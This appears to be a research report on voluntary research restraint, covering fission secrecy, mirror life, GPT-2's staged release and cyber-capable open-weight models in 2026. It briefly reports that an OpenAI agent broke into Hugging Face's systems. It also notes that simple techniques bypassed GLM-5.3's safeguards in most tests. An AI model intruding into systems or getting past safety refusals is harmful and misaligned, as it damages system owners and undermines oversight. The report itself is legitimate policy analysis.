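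BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* also reported no known active project in 2026. However, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) report in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and they expect that some scientists may try despite the warnings. Mirror life remained hypothetical in November 2026, according to Glickstein (2026) in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, but this is weak evidence of restraint because scientists expected to need another ten to thirty years anyway. The better evidence is that researchers who once aimed to create mirror life have publicly abandoned that goal.

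Some scientists question the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Even scientists who oppose mirror bacteria disagree about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Some consider them a useful tool for making drugs, while others think they come too close to a living mirror cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that philanthropies concerned with existential risk have supported much of the recent campaign, while public funders paid for the early research. The philanthropies' role gives sceptics a reason to ask for independent reviews, though it does not make the warning wrong.

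Official bodies have mostly offered support rather than rules. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) report in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and that a Chinese arms control association and an American non-profit jointly called for international safeguards in February 2026. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to put safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start on laws and treaties now because they take a long time.

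### Which features went with lasting restraint

Physicists tried to agree on secrecy twice within fifteen months, so the table treats 1939 and 1940 separately.

| Case | Groups able to act | Agreement on the danger | Time limit | What took over | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two doing the key experiment | Poor | None | Nothing | Under a month |
| Fission, 1940 | A small number in America | Good, once war had spread | None, but a promise of later publication | Government secrecy | Almost six years |
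| Recombinant DNA | Few, but increasing | Good enough for a pause | Until a meeting | NIH guidelines | Seven months |
| H5N1 | Two teams with papers, dozens in the field | Poor | 60 days, then extended | Funding rules | About half a year for papers, a year for research |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Good, with some dissent | None | No binding rules yet | Two years so far |

Having few capable groups helped, because organisers could contact all of them and a refusal was less likely. But it was not enough in 1939, when only two groups had to agree and Joliot-Curie refused.

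Agreement about the danger explains more of the difference between 1939 and 1940. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie all doubted at first that a bomb was near. By June 1940, German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and physicists who still had doubts were willing to be careful. The influenza researchers never reached similar agreement, and after their dispute the work was published in full.

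A time limit made a pause easier to accept but did not make it last. Berg's colleagues could wait for a meeting, and the influenza researchers could wait 60 days, without deciding whether to give up the work for good. Breit instead assured his authors that they would eventually get the credit. The mirror-life appeal has no end date, but researchers give up little by following it, because nobody can build the bacteria yet and the useful molecules remain available. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

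How long restraint lasted was most clearly linked to whether an institution took over. Breit's committee and then the army kept fission papers secret after individual requests had failed to stop publication of the neptunium discovery. The NIH guidelines let biologists end their pause without abandoning all precautions. The influenza advisers had no workable system for sharing redacted details, so their first recommendation lasted only months. These few cases cannot prove that institutions made restraint last, since people also build institutions when they already agree. But voluntary restraint alone did not last much more than a year in any completed case, unless one counts the period after 1940 when American physicists were preparing for war.

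## What happened when developers were asked not to release copies of GPT-2?

A student who planned to publish a copy of the language model GPT-2 changed his mind in June 2019 after private conversations with other researchers. Two recent graduates of Brown University published a different copy that August. OpenAI, which built GPT-2 and had withheld the full version since February, released it in November. Physicists in 1940 could hold back a paper by asking a few journal editors, but anyone with a trained model could upload it themselves, so researchers who wanted to prevent a release had to persuade each developer separately.

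GPT-2 is far weaker than models anyone can now download. In 2019 it was startling because it could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar topic, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company had trained it to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, found through links on Reddit. The largest version contained 1.5 billion learned numbers, called parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, so it published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

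OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many academics thought it was wrong. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret for publicity (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). Others took OpenAI's side. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

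In May the company adopted a policy of staged release. It published a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases it watched how people used the smaller versions. It published the May model partly because it believed many others could already train one as good.

Four research groups got early access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, summarises the contract it used. A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms were stricter than the NSA's voluntary review, and OpenAI could insist on them because the partners wanted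 access to the models.

### Early estimates of the cost of a copy

The day after the announcement, Howard estimated what it would cost to train a copy. OpenAI had trained its previous model in about a month on eight graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train AI. GPT-2 had roughly ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost around $50,000. He doubled this to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a computer to hold them for about $20,000.

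Howard predicted that nobody would succeed for at least a couple of months. He welcomed the time to prepare, but he also saw that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay the $100,000 price, while a small research group that wanted to build defences might not be able to. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Connor Leahy's planned release

On 6 June 2019 Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project. The expensive part was a cluster of specialised chips, which Google had lent him through a free programme for researchers. He believed the cluster was more powerful than OpenAI's. The training took about a week.

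Leahy defended his plan in an essay of about 11,000 words. He thought convincing fake text was coming anyway, and that releasing the model might push people to deal with misinformation sooner. He asked readers to tell him if he was wrong, and promised to change course if they convinced him. Many of those who replied, perhaps most, supported the release.

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, its policy director, and to Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two researchers who built GPT-2. By his account, they did not accuse him of anything. They told him that OpenAI had debated the decision at much greater length than its announcement suggested, and Clark described ways that people might misuse the model. Leahy found the conversation valuable but still intended to publish.

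He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the conversation changed his mind. On 13 June, a week after announcing the release, he cancelled it in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*.

The conversations were private, but they took place only because Leahy had announced his plan in public. Shlegeris has confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy otherwise. Leahy also made it easier to object than most developers do. He gave everyone 25 days' notice and invited objections, so the people who wanted to stop him did not have to discover his plan or work out whom to contact.

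The respect that prominent people showed Leahy probably affected his decision, since he wrote that he had expected hostility and was grateful not to meet it. Some observers suspected that he withheld his copy of GPT-2 because their attention flattered him, but his first conversation, with OpenAI, was the most prestigious, and it did not change his plan to release the model.

### The danger of this model and the precedent for the next

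OpenAI said publicly that it was withholding GPT-2 because this particular model might do harm. Leahy was never fully persuaded of that. Even after cancelling his own release, he wrote that he stood by most of his original essay, though he had become less confident in some of it.

Shlegeris persuaded Leahy with an argument about precedent. Leahy came to believe that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers would need to agree beforehand on how to handle it. If they mocked or punished anyone who delayed a release for safety reasons, he reasoned, developers would race to publish with fewer and fewer checks. He concluded that researchers should respect a colleague's safety concerns even if those concerns later prove mistaken.

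This argument makes a private request much easier, because the person asking does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or describe the danger in so much detail that she helps to spread it. She only has to show that a habit of caution is worth having. But the argument applies to any model that anybody sincerely worries about, so it cannot be used to decide when a developer may stop waiting. Practising on a harmless model may also be poor preparation for a dangerous one, which is likely to be worth far more to its developer.

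Leahy's copy turned out to be nearly harmless. In an *Addendum* posted the same day he changed his mind, he reported that OpenAI had helped him test it properly. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
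| LAMBADA (passages from stories) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mainly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had used similar code and at least as much computing power, but small differences in the training had ruined the result. He had missed this because he had let his training and test data mix and had rushed once he realised what he might have built. He now doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had put online in February.

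He still refused to publish the model. He thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine what he had just said about trust. He later agreed with a reader that the decision was largely symbolic. The request had changed his decision but had not kept a capable model off the internet.

### OpenAI's contacts with other groups

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that since February it had spoken with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT-2", and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

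Some developers had decided to be careful. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, chose not to release its large model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, built a similar model called Grover to study fake news. They withheld its larger versions at first but gave other researchers early access, much as OpenAI had done. By August the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, so the ability to copy GPT-2 was no longer rare.

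But the figure of "more than five" doesn't give a compliance rate, because OpenAI did not say whether all the groups had copied the full-size model, whether it had asked each of them to withhold its model, or how many had wanted to publish. A company that had spent heavily on a model might have kept it private for commercial reasons. The groups that spoke to OpenAI were also probably the more cooperative ones.

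OpenAI did not know how many other efforts to replicate GPT-2 there were. It often could not tell whom to approach inside another organisation, and these conversations required people to talk frankly about unpublished, proprietary work. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". The NSA had similar difficulty in the 1980s, but could name most of the few dozen people in its field.

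### The Brown University copy

Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, with the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model and a page where anyone could try it. Gokaslan and Cohen had been master's students at Brown with no previous experience of language modelling. They had adapted the code for Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's collection of web pages from the same kind of Reddit links. Their model scored about as well as the original on most tests.

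They gave two reasons for releasing it. OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and if two students could copy it, so could many others. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, so publishing one would help defenders. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

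The argument about detection had some merit. In November OpenAI published a tool, built from Facebook's RoBERTa model, that recognised about 95 percent of the text its largest model produced. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) lists RoBERTa among the models that Gokaslan and Cohen's data helped to create. The two people who had undone OpenAI's secrecy had therefore contributed to its best-known defence. However, they could have published the data without the weights, and OpenAI had already released hundreds of thousands of writing samples from each size of GPT-2 to help researchers build detectors.

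Before publishing its copy of GPT-2, the Brown group tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, but never succeeded. OpenAI was looking for people who had copied the model at the time. Contact might not have changed the outcome, because the students objected to OpenAI's whole strategy, whereas Leahy had been willing to give it a chance. But it would have let OpenAI make its case. By November the two sides were in touch, and Solaiman and colleagues thanked Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy for commenting on drafts of their report.

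### The full release in November

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing so. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little risk.

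Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring was incomplete, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that governments and skilled criminal groups would be the hardest to observe.

By then other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a full example of one. The Brown copy was available by 29 August at the latest, 196 days after the February announcement. OpenAI released its own model after 264 days, so for at least the last 68 days anyone could download a model of the same size and similar quality.

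### Explaining the six-month gap

OpenAI's preferred explanation was coordination. Several groups could have published a full-size model before late August, and none did. Hugging Face and the Grover team explained their caution publicly, so it would be unfair to attribute all of this to commercial secrecy. But Leahy is the only developer known to have announced a release and then cancelled it after hearing from others, and his copy was weak. If nobody had talked to him and he had repaired the model before publishing it on 1 July, the public would have had a good copy at most 59 days earlier than it did. More probably, persuading him did not delay public access to a good copy at all.

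The cost of training a copy probably discouraged hobbyists, but it does not explain why the people who did try took so long. Gokaslan and colleagues valued their computing time at about $50,000, as Howard had predicted in February. Most students could not have afforded that, but a company could, and Leahy and the Brown group both used free computing time from Google.

The skill and labour required explain more of the delay. Leahy had enough hardware and still failed, and the Brown students had to rebuild a dataset that OpenAI had described only briefly. OpenAI made this work harder by withholding the data and training code as well as the weights. It therefore caused part of the delay, but by keeping its own work secret rather than by asking others to do the same. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful for a model that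 was so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent.

People have also argued that the danger was never serious. The record since 2019 mostly supports them, because developers went on to release much stronger text generators and nobody has traced a disaster to GPT-2. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it used to believe that very capable AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release before leaving the company, objected strongly. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this depended on expecting a leap, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage feared that the company was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

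Brundage has the stronger argument about the February 2019 decision, because OpenAI could not have known how people would use the model and could learn more by waiting a few months, with little downside. But if the danger was small, the episode was also an easy test of restraint. Developers gave up little by waiting, yet one of the few groups that had a working copy and no commercial reason to keep it secret still published it.

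OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time "to test for bias" and "to prepare for misuse", in the words of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Its partners used those months to study propaganda, detection and readers' trust. The paper also recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors would not lose access for publishing unflattering results.

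### What became of the norm

The idea of staged release outlasted GPT-2, but few developers practised it in the same form. OpenAI let people use GPT-3, a much larger successor, through an online service and did not publish the weights. This in effect replaced a temporary delay with indefinite control, which did not require anyone else's cooperation until somebody trained a rival model. When OpenAI announced plans for another open language model in April 2025, its chief operating officer called it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

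Other developers found the staged approach hard to carry through. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 about efforts like these. He found "some minor successes" in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall and resistance from researchers and their institutions.

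Leahy soon helped to build open copies of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce it. They began with the free Google computing time that he still had from his GPT-2 project. On 21 March 2021 EleutherAI published two models called GPT-Neo, the larger of which had 2.7 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the model he had withheld 21 months earlier. The group had had the files for months, but its members saw the models as practice for much larger ones, were busy fixing problems in their code, and did not expect many people to want them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

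EleutherAI did discuss the risks. In a post explaining its policy, it argued that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that building a bigger model worked. Rich and dangerous groups could then train their own, it argued, after a delay that OpenAI had put at about six months at best. It said that keeping the weights private would mainly exclude academics and independent safety researchers, who needed to look inside large models to study them. Leahy told VentureBeat that the spread of such models would "not be meaningfully derailed" by anything his group did.

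This was partly consistent with Leahy's decision in 2019. He had argued then that researchers should take their time and listen to one another's concerns, and he had never promised to keep every model private. But he had also deferred to OpenAI's judgement about its own invention, which EleutherAI did not do. EleutherAI later told the US Senate in a written statement that its founders had started the group because OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was stifling research. A private conversation had persuaded Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2, but within two years he had reached a different conclusion about GPT-3.

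EleutherAI did accept one limit. It would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what the model might do. That limit would restrain a group at the frontier, but it would not stop anyone from copying a model that a larger company had already announced.

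## Can private requests stop open-weight releases today?

Private requests could still delay or change an open-weight release, but they are unlikely to keep an ability off the internet for long. At least seven companies now publish strong models, and most have commercial reasons to continue. Nobody has documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an outsider's private request stopped, delayed or altered such a release. Some requests may have succeeded without becoming public, but new models came out so steadily that these requests cannot have slowed the field much.

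### Who publishes the strongest weights?

The lead among open models changed hands several times in the second half of 2026. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised to release the weights within ten days. In August another Beijing company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), launched GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model tied with Kimi K3 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

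By 20 October the phone maker Xiaomi had the top open model, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above both Xiaomi's model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covers the next step, in early November, when Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

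Brand and Lambert also describe new open models from DeepSeek and two American companies, Nvidia and Reflection. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds Alibaba's Qwen models, which developers around the world have adopted.

| Company | Country | Recent open-weight model | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ahead of other open models in late October 2026 |
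| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Top open model on 20 October |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Level with the top open model in August |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash 1017 | Strong performance at a low price |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen family | Widely adopted |
| Reflection | United States | Beam 1.0 | Strongest American model under a permissive licence |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Strong for its size |

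That makes seven companies that each decide for themselves whether to release weights, and there are probably more. Tencent may be another, since a People's Daily article on Chinese open models, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026), mentions its new Hy4 model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 and could release more, and any other company that now keeps its weights private could do the same.

On the other hand, the Chinese government could overrule five of the seven. Webster argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or other means. But a foreign researcher's private letter is unlikely to persuade it to.

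Each release also increases the number of people who could make the next one, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, after publishing GLM-5.2's weights in June. The extra training raised the model's score from 24.4 to 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Another group with enough computing power, good training tasks and skilled staff could have started from the same published weights, and could still do so even if all seven companies were persuaded to stop releasing weights.

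### How many months do open models trail?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models in a July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

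AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. It found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a closed model four months older at hacking, and to one six months older overall. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3 was also about four months behind leading American systems at hacking.

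The gap varies widely by skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have passed GPT-6 Astra on a general index, but open models still looked much weaker at long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 in a similar but not identical test, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

If one open developer agrees to wait, the delay lasts only until another open developer releases a model with the same ability. The leading open developer's lead over its open rivals therefore matters more to a requester than the gap between open and closed developers. In August, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open models at hacking. CAISI had given Kimi K3 a score of only 32 percent on ExploitBench, and two months after GLM-5.3 came out, Irregular had still not seen a better open model. Persuading Z.ai alone to wait might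 have given defenders a couple of months to find and repair flaws with the help of stronger closed models.

### Why companies give models away

Moonshot had a practical reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power to serve them. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines, which Krywko argues could spread it far more widely than Moonshot could by hosting it. Webster similarly argues that Chinese start-ups in general have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models. He adds that DeepSeek's sudden fame in 2025 showed them how an open release could attract investors and talented staff.

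A company can publish a model's weights and still earn money. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) lists paid hosting, services that run AI agents, and customised models as sources of income. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, also reports that Chinese models had led usage for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can access many models. Price is part of the appeal. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, using GLM-5.2 can cost as little as a quarter of what comparable closed models cost.

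Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run models, so it benefits when good models are free, whoever makes them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants American companies to publish more weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution, and his company sells access to closed models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that both sides have a lot of money at stake.

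Some reasons for releasing model weights have little to do with money. AISI points out that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent the concentration of power. By contrast, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

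These motives affect what a private request can achieve. A start-up that relies on other people's chips would lose much of its business by keeping its weights private, but it could wait two weeks or remove one dangerous capability without losing much. Someone who publishes to spread power will be harder to persuade, especially if the request comes from a company that sells closed models.

In late July 2026 several American companies defended open weights in an open letter. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the letter warned against "premature restrictions". OpenAI signed it too, despite the fears of one of its own officials. A signatory could oppose restrictions and still agree to hold back a particular model. But it would have to explain the exception to its staff and customers, which would be awkward if the reason were a private conversation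 with a competitor.

### Support and control in China

Chinese officials encourage open models but have kept the option of restricting them. In July the state news agency Xinhua presented open weights as a way to give poorer countries affordable AI. In the same article, it reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year (Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026).

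Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that month that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster does not read this as an unconditional endorsement of open weights, as some observers did, because Xi's next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. Since officials let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that they did not consider those models unacceptably risky. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, but thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

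In October China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert think the alarm is overblown, since open-source technology would receive automatic approval. But the ministry could later use the same system to refuse approval.

A Chinese developer therefore has good reason to care more about its own government's view than about a foreigner's. Political tensions make a request from an American even less likely to succeed. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, and in July the US government accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property. Either company might suspect that an American who asked it to withhold a model was really trying to slow a competitor. A Chinese security researcher with the same evidence would probably be more persuasive.

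### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Selected partners would get the model first, and only verified users would have access to its most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

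Z.ai had reason to be careful with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model was slightly better at finding flaws than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations, but much worse at turning them into attacks.

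On 17 August, while GLM-5.3's weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned that open models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Z.ai released the weights after the two-week delay anyway.

Critics of such warnings could cite July tests in which American and British government evaluators ran Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. The model never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

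The evidence on GLM-5.3 was more worrying, but it came after the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. According to Securities Times' *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That difference could be due to chance. These success rates are far below Z.ai's own ExploitBench score because ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress.

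Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its criticism deserves some scepticism. But CAISI's assessment supports Anthropic's main claim about GLM-5.3's ability, and Irregular later found that the model refused none of the attacks it was asked to carry out.

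Z.ai does not appear to have answered Anthropic's report publicly. Securities Times covered the report the next day and repeated Z.ai's August description of its three safeguards, which were a filter outside the model, checks on the purpose of a task while the model works, and refusals trained into the model. Z.ai had acknowledged that only the trained refusals would still work after people downloaded the weights. When Irregular published its findings in October, Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

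At launch, however, Z.ai had made a reasonable case for releasing the model. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers also needed advanced defensive tools, not just the organisations to which closed-model companies chose to give access. It also promised to audit some open-source projects for flaws. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Z.ai said in September that 100 security firms were using its models, which also means it earns money from the skill its critics wanted it to restrict.

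Nobody has documented a private approach to Z.ai before either Brockman's warning or Anthropic's report. Someone may still have made one, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. Z.ai had announced the release two weeks ahead, so an outsider could have acted in time without inside information. The company already accepted that hacking was a risk, and its security partners were testing the model. A partner who found a serious problem could have asked for a longer delay without embarrassing anyone. Brockman's post was much harder to act on because Z.ai would have seemed to give in to a competitor.

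### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing skills

Two months later, Moonshot changed its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced that ability by cutting hacking data. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service, then published the weights about a week and a half later.

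ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that the launch came as Chinese companies faced growing scrutiny over cybersecurity. Anthropic had published its criticism of GLM-5.3 less than four weeks earlier. This public pressure may have influenced Moonshot, but the company could have started the work before then. No report mentions a private request.

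Removing a skill is a compromise that lets a developer keep most of the benefits of openness. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* still advertised major advances in coding. But the protection may not last, because coding and hacking draw on many of the same abilities, and Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3 that further training can add a lot to a finished model. A skilled group with enough computing power could try to put back what Moonshot removed.

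### Persuasion inside a company

Delaying a release is easier from inside the company. On the day Anthropic published its report on GLM-5.3, Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. At the time, people across the industry were calling for slower work on autonomous AI so that safety measures could catch up.

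Employees with doubts about a model avoid most of the difficulties the researcher faced in the hypothetical case. They usually hear of a release in time, know who will decide, and can show that person the full test results. Nobody is likely to suspect them of working for a competitor.

OpenAI also keeps its strongest models on its own servers, so a launch is easier to reverse than an open release. But a company's internal decision binds only that company. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro within six weeks of OpenAI's delay.

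### Why successful requests may stay hidden

A developer that agrees to a private request has little reason to disclose it. It can announce "additional safety testing", which sounds responsible, instead of admitting that a competitor or a government persuaded it. For a Chinese company, admitting that it had followed American advice could be politically costly. The person who made the request will usually keep quiet too, because a developer embarrassed by the disclosure may not listen again. Leahy's case is public only because he chose to write about it.

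If a private request persuades a developer to cancel an unannounced model, outsiders may see no sign of it. Failed requests are easier to discover, because the weights appear online and the person who asked is free to complain. Known cases will therefore make requests look less successful than they are. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's removal of hacking data could have resulted from private requests, but the companies could also have acted on their own initiative.

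If there were hidden requests, they did not stop Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and DeepSeek from publishing strong new models between July and November 2026, and AISI had already found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing. The gap might have narrowed faster without private requests, but the release dates can't show whether it would have. To find out, a researcher would have to ask developers in confidence which models they had delayed, changed or cancelled, who had contacted them beforehand, and what they would have done otherwise.

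## What happened when the NSA asked AI companies to pause code-breaking research in 2026?

By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reportedly all paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The fullest account is a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by 6 December.

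The requests over GPT-2 concerned models that developers had already trained. The NSA asked these companies to stop looking for results, and that request is harder to evaluate because nobody can say what the companies would have found.

### From the summer to 6 December

The government was already replacing much of the encryption in use, because a large enough quantum computer could break it. In June President Trump signed an order on moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Federal agencies had until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

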